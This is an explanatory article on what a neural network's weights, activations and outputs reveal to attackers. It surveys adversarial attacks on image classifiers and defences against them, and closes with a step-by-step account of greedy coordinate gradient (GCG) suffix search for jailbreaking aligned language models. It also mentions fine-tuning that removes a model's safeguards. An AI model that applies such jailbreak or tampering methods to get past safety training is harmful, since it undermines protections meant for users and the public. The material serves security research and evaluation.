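# What a neural network's weights and activations reveal to an attacker

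## What is inside a neural network and what an attacker can see

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. It takes in numbers that represent a picture, a sentence or a medical record, and returns numbers that represent an answer. To do this, it uses two sets of numbers that an ordinary user never sees, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations as it works out each answer, so they change from one input to the next. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, have spent more than a decade working out what an attacker could do with each.

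An attacker with a copy of the model can read every weight and recompute every activation, which security researchers call white-box access. An attacker who can only send inputs to a service and read the replies has black-box access. The difference is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through on paper.

### A network with two inputs

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each result (the word "weights" usually covers the biases too). Every layer but the last then applies a non-linear function, which in a ReLU network is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, call the ReLU's input the pre-activation and its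 output the activation. The last layer's outputs are the logits, one raw score for each class.

Take a network with inputs x1 and x2, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. Its first layer computes two pre-activations:

- unit 1: x1 − x2 + 1
- unit 2: x1 + x2 − 4

Its last layer turns the activations z1 and z2 into two logits:

- class A: 2·z1 − z2 − 1
- class B: −z1 + 2·z2 + 3

For the input (2, 1), unit 1 has pre-activation 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which the ReLU keeps. Unit 2 has 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The logits are therefore 2·2 − 0 − 1 = 3 for A and −2 + 0 + 3 = 1 for B, so the label is A. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 88% for A and 12% for B. Some commercial services return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are −0.127 and −2.127.

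For this input, unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). For any input with this pattern, unit 1 outputs its pre-activation unchanged and unit 2 outputs 0, so substituting the first layer into the last removes the ReLU. Logit A becomes 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 1 and logit B becomes −x1 + x2 + 2. Each is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

The same holds for a ReLU network of any depth. Write W(1) to W(L) for the weight matrices of its L layers. For each hidden layer, write D for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. While the pattern stays fixed, the output is F·x plus a constant vector, where

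F = W(L) D(L−1) W(L−1) … D(1) W(1).

In the small network, W(1) has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and D(1) has diagonal (1, 0), so D(1)W(1) keeps the first row of W(1) and sets the second to zero. Multiplying by W(2), whose rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), gives F the rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1), the same coefficients that the substitution produced. The constant vector, here (1, 2), combines the biases after they have passed through the same matrices.

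Each of the four possible patterns has its own affine function:

| Pattern | Where it holds | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x2 < x1 + 1 and x1 + x2 < 4 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 1 | −x1 + x2 + 2 |
| (1, 1) | x2 < x1 + 1 and x1 + x2 > 4 | x1 − 3·x2 + 5 | x1 + 3·x2 − 6 |
| (0, 1) | x2 > x1 + 1 and x1 + x2 > 4 | −x1 − x2 + 3 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 5 |
| (0, 0) | x2 > x1 + 1 and x1 + x2 < 4 | −1 | 3 |

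The four areas are the network's linear regions, and the two lines that separate them are activation boundaries, where one unit switches on or off. Moving the input from (2, 1) to (4, 1) crosses the line x1 + x2 = 4 and switches unit 2 on. The logits become 6 and 1, whereas the old region's formula would have given 7 and −1. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (2019) works through a similar table for three hidden units and shows that adding a layer without a ReLU does not change the regions. A further layer with ReLUs adds boundaries, which bend wherever they meet a boundary of an earlier layer. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that neighbouring regions with different activation patterns can share the same function when a whole layer is off, because nothing from earlier layers gets through.

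### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to the input lists how fast that output changes as each input number changes slightly. Inside a linear region, these rates are the entries of F, which *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) identifies as the network's Jacobian, the matrix of all such rates. At (2, 1), A leads B by 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 1 = 2, so the gradient of the lead is (3, −3). Lowering x1 and raising x2 by equal amounts shrinks the lead fastest. For an image classifier, the same calculation gives the rates for every pixel at once.

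One can also hold the input fixed and measure how fast an output changes as each weight changes. For logit A at (2, 1), the weight from unit 1 to class A has rate 2, which is unit 1's activation. The weights from x1 and x2 into unit 1 have rates 4 and 2. The weights into unit 2 have rate zero because that unit is off. Training adjusts the weights using rates like these, computed for a measure of error called the loss. An attacker can use them to find the weights whose corruption would do the most damage. The rates 4 and 2 are also in the same ratio as the inputs 2 and 1, so someone who saw only the weight gradient could learn the ratio of the two inputs in the record that produced it.

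### What a language model adds

Chatbots run on transformers, networks that handle text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. The vector at one token position after a given block is called a hidden state, and it is often several thousand numbers long. Each block computes an update for each position, drawing partly on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and adds it to the vector there. Researchers call this running sum of the starting vector and all the updates so far the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, so a change made in one block carries forward to later ones. Servers also cache some of attention's intermediate results to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

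The last weight matrix, the output layer, multiplies the final hidden state to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most current transformers use smoother functions than ReLU, and attention multiplies activations by one another, so the exact formula for F does not carry over, but gradients do. The harder obstacle for an attacker is that text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) avoids this obstacle by treating the model as a function from continuous activation vectors to the tokens that follow. An attacker who can set those vectors directly can change them by small amounts, as in an attack on an image classifier.

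### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks that broke most of 12 published language-model defences in over 90% of attempts. It defines three settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states, and can compute the gradient of any internal or output value with respect to the inputs or weights. In the black-box setting with logits, the attacker sends inputs and receives scores for all possible classes or tokens. In the generation-only setting, the attacker receives only the text or the predicted class. The two black-box settings can be called score access and label-only access for short.

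Score access reveals much more than label-only access, even on the small network. Suppose an attacker queries (2, 1) and then (2.5, 1). Label-only access returns "A" both times, while score access returns logits of 3 and 1, then 4 and 0.5. Dividing each change by the step of 0.5 gives 2 and −1, the first column of F, and a third query that varies the second input would give the other column. Score access therefore lets an attacker estimate input gradients without seeing the weights, though with this simple method the number of queries grows with the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers to vary. Probabilities reveal a little less than logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

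Someone with label-only access to a chatbot can still send the same prompt many times and count the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) notes that an evaluator who can see logits and log-probabilities doesn't need to do this sampling.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but sources define it differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives as examples an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows the weights but not the training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count sampling probabilities as grey-box, while Nasr and colleagues count them as black-box. NIST includes training data in white-box knowledge, while Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box"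 access. The table below takes its black-box and white-box columns from Nasr and colleagues and uses "grey-box" for partial inside knowledge that excludes the weights.

| Quantity | Label-only | Score access | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen class or generated text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Logits or probabilities | no | yes | often | yes |
| Architecture | no | no | often | yes |
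| Activations and hidden states | no | no | sometimes, in part | yes |
| Gradient with respect to the input | no | by estimate | by estimate, if scores are visible | yes |
| Gradient with respect to the weights | no | no | no | yes |
| Weights | no | no | no | yes |
| Training data | no | no | sometimes | not necessarily |

White-box access includes everything the black-box levels offer, since anyone with the weights can compute the scores and labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

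### Reading and changing

The table covers what an attacker can read. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists permission to change the model separately. For instance, a company may let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without showing them its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

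Their own experiment measured how much more an attacker gains from changing a model than from changing its prompt. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods meant to make it forget hazardous biology. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The method they rated best reduced the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. They then tried five attacks through the prompt, and the best raised the score only to 28%, even though two of the five were guided by gradients. The best of six attacks that altered activations or weights raised it to 66%. Another of the eight methods held the score to 36%, but it left a model that struggled to write fluent text.

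### Who has white-box access in 2026

Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data.

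Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. Open-weight models also matter to the security of closed models, because an attacker can develop an attack on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try it on a closed one. If the attack works on the closed model, it is said to transfer.

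Only insiders and thieves have white-box access to closed models. Insiders include some employees, any outside evaluators with full access, and whoever runs the servers. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a method for checking that a remote machine has run a model faithfully, assumes an attacker on the serving side who sees hidden states and can tamper with weights, activations or prompts. RAND, the American research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that an attacker who stole a model's weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

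Weights are easier to guard than ideas. A follow-up report from RAND observes that a company can keep weights on secured servers, while insights about algorithms leak through conversations and visible screens. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after an alleged recording attempt. A hidden microphone might pick up talk about a model's architecture, which is grey-box knowledge, but it would not capture billions of weights.

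### Four goals

NIST classifies attacks on predictive models by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy. Attacks on availability, such as inputs that make a service slow and costly to run, can succeed with black-box access alone. Attacks on integrity and privacy have four goals for which the model's internal values matter more.

An attacker who wants wrong outputs can leave the model unchanged and alter the input until an image classifier names the wrong object or a chatbot writes something its developer trained it to refuse. The input gradient is the most direct guide to which changes to make.

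Another goal is to copy the model, either by getting the weights themselves or by building a network that gives the same answers. A white-box attacker already has the weights. A black-box attacker has only the answers, but three queries are enough to reveal F in one region of the small network, which suggests that an attacker may be able to rebuild much of a model from its answers alone.

A third target is private data, either a record in the training set or the text another user is typing into a shared service. An attacker can learn about this data from quantities that depend on it, such as log-probabilities, hidden states and weight gradients. NIST groups this goal with model copying under privacy, although copying a model harms its owner, while recovering data harms the people it describes.

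Finally, an attacker may want to change how the model behaves, either for everyone who uses it or in circumstances the attacker has chosen. To do this, the attacker must be able to change activations or weights. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) lists flipped memory bits, hijacked files and inserted modules among the routes to the weights. Very small changes can be enough. In the two-input network, reversing the sign of the weight between unit 1 and class A, from 2 to −2, lowers logit A from 3 to −5 for the input (2, 1). Logit B stays at 1, so the label changes from A to B.

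## Gradients and the misclassified image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Researchers have studied such examples longest in image classifiers. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. Under the usual rule, an attacker can change each number by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. The results below are for untargeted attacks.

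### One step along the gradient

Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Changing the image by η changes the score by w·η. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε lowers the score most by moving every input the full distance ε, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score falls by ε·m·n. For 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.02 and a limit of 8/255, the score falls by about 1.93. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, an image that started at 73% probability ends at 28%.

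Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. The sum of n random terms, each +εm or −εm, has a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, which is about 0.035 here. Following the signs of the weights has √n times as much effect, or about 55 times here, so the advantage grows with the size of the image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this argument into an attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A deep network has no single weight vector w, so they used the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute:

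x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Changing an input to raise the loss pushes the model towards a mistake. On the two-input network of the previous section, the gradient of A's lead at (2, 1) was (3, −3). Moving each coordinate by 0.5 against the sign of its gradient gives (1.5, 1.5), which lowers A's lead from 2 to −1 and changes the label to B. No activation boundary lies between the two points, so the gradient gives the new lead exactly.

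For a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both tests allowed changes of 0.25, far more than 8/255, but people could still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to protect the deeper network. Training it on digits with random noise left its error rate on FGSM images between 86% and 90%, while training it on FGSM images cut that rate to 17.9%.

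They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. If the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same linear region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more region boundaries than a random direction did. The combined effect of many small changes still explains why the attack can work, but the gradient at the starting image only roughly predicts how the output changes after a full step.

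### Many smaller steps

An attacker can deal with this by taking a short step, computing the gradient again and repeating. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, does this with one addition:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any input more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack starts from a random point inside the allowed range. To see how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

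They also used PGD as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each batch of training images with PGD and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. The table shows how one CIFAR-10 network trained this way fared against attackers with its weights and attackers with only a surrogate.

| Model whose gradients the attacker used | Attack | Accuracy left |
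|---|---|---|
| None | no attack | 87.3% |
| The network itself | FGSM | 56.1% |
| The network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| A separately trained copy with the same defence | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| A copy without the defence | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |

Seven attack steps lowered the network's accuracy by 37 points when the attacker had its weights, by 23 points when the attacker had a similar defended network as a surrogate, and by barely one point when the surrogate was undefended.

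Against image classifiers, algorithms that need little compute, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), find far better attacks than people do. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in computer security, where the best attacks generally come from human ingenuity. Gradient search over a language model's discrete tokens is much less reliable.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

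As with the two-input network, an attacker with score access can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each input. Twenty steps of PGD would take more than 61,000.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used two queries per input, one on each side of the original value, for greater accuracy. Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 268,203 inputs, so a single gradient would have taken 536,406 queries. They instead estimated 128 entries at a time and updated those inputs before estimating more. They also began with a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged it to cover the image, and later concentrated on the areas where changes had mattered most. Their attack was about as successful as the best white-box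 attack of the time, though much slower. The estimates did not have to be precise, since the signs of a gradient alone are enough for FGSM.

Using random directions takes even fewer queries. The attacker picks a random sign for every input, moves the whole image a tiny distance in that direction and records how much the score changes. Weighting each direction by its recorded change and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. For the linear score above, 100 directions take 101 queries, and following the signs of the estimate shifts the score by about 0.28, a seventh of the full effect with a thirtieth of the queries. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so even a precise estimate soon becomes outdated.

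Some attacks do not estimate gradients. Square Attack, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes as a state-of-the-art score-based method, tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. The paper's defence disturbs the scores by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number. This never changes which class scores highest, so ordinary users still get the same labels, but the defence does not hinder label-only attacks.

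### Following the boundary with labels only

If the service returns only a label, small changes to an image usually don't change the output, except at the decision boundary, where the label switches. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies and bring it closer to the original.

In the two-input network, for example, the attacker wants a point that gets label B but is close to (2, 1), which gets label A. The attacker already knows that (2, 4) gets B. Four queries, each halving the interval between the two points, show that the label switches between x2 = 1.56 and x2 = 1.75. (The true value is 1.67.) The attacker then makes tiny random moves around that point and notes the label each one gives. The moves that give B tend to lower x1 and raise x2, which reveals that the boundary runs diagonally. Following the boundary towards (2, 1) leads to (1.67,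 1.33), where the largest change to either input is 0.33, half of what it was at the first crossing.

On a real image, the attacker has to repeat this search in thousands of dimensions. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that this can take up to tens of thousands of queries, nearly all of them for very similar images. A service can look for this pattern by comparing new queries with recent ones, which is called stateful detection. This requires no change to the model, but the service has to store what its users send.

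### Borrowing another model's gradient

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs FGSM or PGD on a surrogate model and hopes that the resulting image also fools the target. The target receives nothing suspicious until that image arrives. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 how to build the surrogate by querying the target and training a new network on its outputs. Chen and colleagues noted that this approach had worked only for small networks trained on handwritten digits and was hard to scale to ImageNet. An attacker can often skip the training and download a public classifier for the same task. The surrogate only has to make mistakes similar to the target's, which is a much more modest aim than copying the target's weights.

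Success depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 14,950 evaluations of 59 black-box attacks and found that examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. The two surrogates in Mądry and colleagues' experiment differed in this way, and the one that shared the target's defence was far more useful. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot know in advance which surrogate is close enough. Transfer methods have also been difficult to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found no standard benchmark for them and proposed one.

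### The attacks compared on the same models

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) compared score-based and transfer attacks on the same eleven ImageNet classifiers. These attacks have no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The new score-based attack uses a diffusion model, which builds an image from noise in many steps, and adjusts the unfinished image at some of those steps according to the target's scores. With 60 queries at each of the adjusted steps, the best of its six versions reduced the targets' average accuracy to 21.3%. The strongest transfer attack, which relies on a surrogate model, reduced it to 17.7%. The new attack needed more queries to outperform it. With 120 per step, four of the six versions reduced accuracy to between 12.1% and 16.7%.

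In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) compared label-only and score-based attacks, including their own method of the same name, with a budget of about 500 queries per image. They attacked two undefended ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B. Each cell below gives the share of 100 images on which the attack succeeded, followed by the average size of the largest change to any input.

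| Attack | Access | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | labels | 100%, 0.361 | 100%, 0.563 |
| GeoDA | labels | 100%, 0.180 | 100%, 0.190 |
| Contract And Conquer | labels | 100%, 0.153 | 100%, 0.165 |
| Square Attack | scores | 98%, 0.250 | 26%, 0.250 |
| Contract And Conquer | scores | 100%, 0.122 | 100%, 0.144 |

HopSkipJump and GeoDA score 100% because both start from an image that is already misclassified, so the better measure is how close they get to the original. Square Attack works within a fixed limit and can fail, as it mostly did on ViT-B. Zheng and colleagues also found vision transformers and newer convolutional networks harder to attack by queries than older designs, and suggested that this was because their decision boundaries are smoother. The two rows for Contract And Conquer show the effect of scores most clearly, since the method is the same in both.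 With scores, the change needed was 20% smaller on ResNet-50 and 13% smaller on ViT-B.

With a few hundred queries, an attacker can fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. But even in the best of these attacks, the average change to the image was almost eight times the limit researchers usually use for white-box attacks on ImageNet, which is 4/255, or about 0.016.

### A black-box attack with a proof of success

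Contract And Conquer is unusual because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It combines queries with a surrogate:

1. Query the target on a few hundred images near the chosen one, and train a small surrogate on its answers.
2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find an image that fools the surrogate.
3. Send that image to the target, and stop if it fools the target too.
4. Otherwise add the image and the target's answer to the training data, shrink the search area around the failed image, and train the surrogate again.

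The proof that this eventually succeeds rests on three assumptions. The surrogate must agree with the target on every image queried so far, and for each of those images, half the gap between the surrogate's top two probabilities must exceed some constant c. The surrogate's gradients must be bounded, so that no probability changes by more than G times the largest change to any input. And the gradient attack on the surrogate must succeed in every round.

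Each failed attempt then lies closer to the one before it. If the search radius starts at r and shrinks by a factor t per round, the distance after k rounds is at most t^k·r. Once this distance falls below c/G, the surrogate's probabilities cannot change enough between successive attempts to alter its label. If the target had labelled the previous attempt correctly, the surrogate would have learned that label and given the new attempt the same one. The attack on the surrogate would then have failed, which contradicts the third assumption. The previous attempt must therefore have already fooled the target.

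The proof depends mostly on the third assumption. If the target has no adversarial example within the search radius, the surrogate cannot satisfy all three assumptions indefinitely, and the proof provides no guarantee. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that an attacker can check the assumptions in practice and meet them by choosing a suitable surrogate.

The paper's settings also make the guarantee slow to take effect. The search radius starts at 0.125 and shrinks by only 1% per round. After the first 300 queries for training data, a budget of 500 leaves at most 200 rounds, enough to shrink the radius to about 0.017. Since c cannot exceed 0.5, the proof would apply within the budget only if G were below about 30. G is at least 64 for a classifier that an attacker can move from near certainty in one class to near certainty in another with a change of 4/255. The average changes in the label-only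 tests on ImageNet were also larger than 0.125, so it is unclear whether the proof covers all of those images. The experiments are good evidence that the attack works, but the guarantee probably explains little of its success.

Another method, Certifiable Attack, guarantees a probability of success instead. It constructs a distribution of altered images, from which the attacker can draw one without first testing it on the target. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), this randomness makes it particularly effective against stateful detection, though an attack without the guarantee can find adversarial examples with fewer queries.

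### Gradient masking

When a gradient attack fails, the model may be robust, or its gradients may just be unusable. Suppose a defender multiplies both logits of the two-input network by 100. At (2, 1), A's lead grows from 2 to 200, and the probability of B drops to about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. But the scaling doesn't change the label at any point, so (1.5, 1.5) still fools the network, and attacks that use only labels work as well as before.

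This is gradient masking, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made widely known in 2018 when they broke a series of published defences that relied on it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) lists the three causes they identified. Gradients shatter when a defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful slope. They become stochastic when the defence adds randomness, so that each gradient points in a different direction. They can also vanish or explode, as in the example of the multiplied logits. Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction but replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the attacker can treat the output as equal to the input. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for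 Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was the only defence that survived the white-box attacks by Athalye and colleagues.

Some attack results suggest that a network's gradients are masked. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack works better, that suggests the white-box attacker used the wrong method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) adds that repeated steps should beat a single step, and that larger changes should succeed more often. With no limit on the change, any attack should succeed every time, since the attacker can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a network for reading ballot marks still had 16% accuracy under a repeated gradient attack with no effective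 limit on the size of the change. Its researchers treated this as masking and changed the attack's loss function.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* warns that a model can pass these checks and still be masking its gradients. In an extreme example from *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), models with a small extra network in front kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, but other attacks could break them completely.

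Evaluators now guard against masking by combining different kinds of attack. The standard package, AutoAttack, runs several gradient attacks along with Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Neither kind is enough alone. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examined attacks that change only a few pixels. When attacks could change 50 pixels in an ImageNet image, a random search that masking does not affect did worse than a gradient attack on three of five models, by 9.8 points on one of them.

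### How robust image classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that lowers the figure. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, an undefended network scores 94.8% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' defence scores 44.0% under attack. The best model, from 2024, scores 73.7% after adversarial training that included 300 million synthetic images, so it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when the attacker has the weights.

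Several entries show masking. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more gradient attack reduced its score to 7.4%. Another model, built around a differential equation, fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when evaluators added examples transferred from the network it was based on. In both cases, methods available to a black-box attacker exposed weaknesses that the standard test had missed.

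The second-placed model adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, to the leading model. This seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the combined model as the most robust on CIFAR-10. But BPDA reduces its accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the model without MeanSparse. *MeanSparse* (2024) had reported that a significant gain remained on a smaller network under an adaptive attack its developers designed. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, RobustBench also shows BPDA lowering the MeanSparse entry from 44.8% to 42.3%, below the best model's 42.7%.

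Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The strongest had 79.7% accuracy on ordinary images. With changes of up to 4/255, its accuracy was 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The small difference is reassuring, since a model that relied on gradient masking would probably have lost much more accuracy under AutoAttack.

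Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Under the limits used above, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. A company that expects few attacks may reasonably decide that this loss of accuracy is too large.

The protection also covers only the changes a model was trained to resist. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. They adjusted 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, guided only by the classifiers' probabilities, so the search needed access to scores but not gradients. Each run tried at most 11,000 images, in up to 500 rounds of 22. They then showed 1,008 of the resulting images to 60 people and asked which of the two classes each belonged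 to. A classifier agreed with individual participants about half the time, no better than chance, on images from searches that involved it. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time.

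## Prompt search on language models with and without the weights

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A prompt that gets past this training is called a jailbreak, and people wrote the first ones by hand. An attacker with the weights would like to find jailbreaks automatically by following a gradient, as with images. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and text cannot change by a very small amount.

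A white-box attacker can compute how the output would respond if a token's vector moved slightly, but the moved vector almost never belongs to any token. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) describe three ways around this problem in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for prompt search. Continuous-relaxation methods adjust the vectors freely and convert them back to tokens during or after the search. Gradient-based methods use the gradient to pick whole tokens to try. Gradient-free methods only measure how well each candidate prompt works.

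### Greedy coordinate gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient-based method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, which it improves one token at a time.

The search needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that starts this way tends to carry on and answer. Aiming for a complete harmful answer would have tied the search to one wording among many. Aiming for only the first word would have been too loose, since a suffix could succeed by telling the model to do something harmless instead. For a prompt x and a target opening y, the loss is

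L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table of token vectors gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike a lookup it has a gradient. The gradient gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position in the suffix.
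2. At each position, shortlist the tokens whose scores predict the largest fall in the loss.
3. Pick a random set of single-token swaps from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each resulting prompt, and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

An example shows why the last part matters. Suppose the suffix has one token, each token's vector is a single number e, and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token has e = 0, so the loss is 1 and its slope is −2.

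| Token | e | Loss predicted from the slope | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Q | 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.04 |
| R | 3 | −5 | 4 |

Ranking by the gradient puts R first because it treats the slope as constant. But R overshoots and quadruples the loss, while Q almost removes it. *ADAPT* (2026) builds on GCG to find prompts that activate chosen features inside a model. It identifies this as GCG's working assumption, since the gradient at a token has to predict the effect of swapping that token in.

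Because the prediction is rough, GCG relies heavily on trial and error. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single swaps. Zou and colleagues tested 512 of them per step for 500 steps, or 256,000 prompts for one suffix, and these tests took up most of the computing time. The gradient only determines the pool from which the tested swaps are chosen at random. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with an estimate that a separate predictor makes from one of the model's hidden states, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

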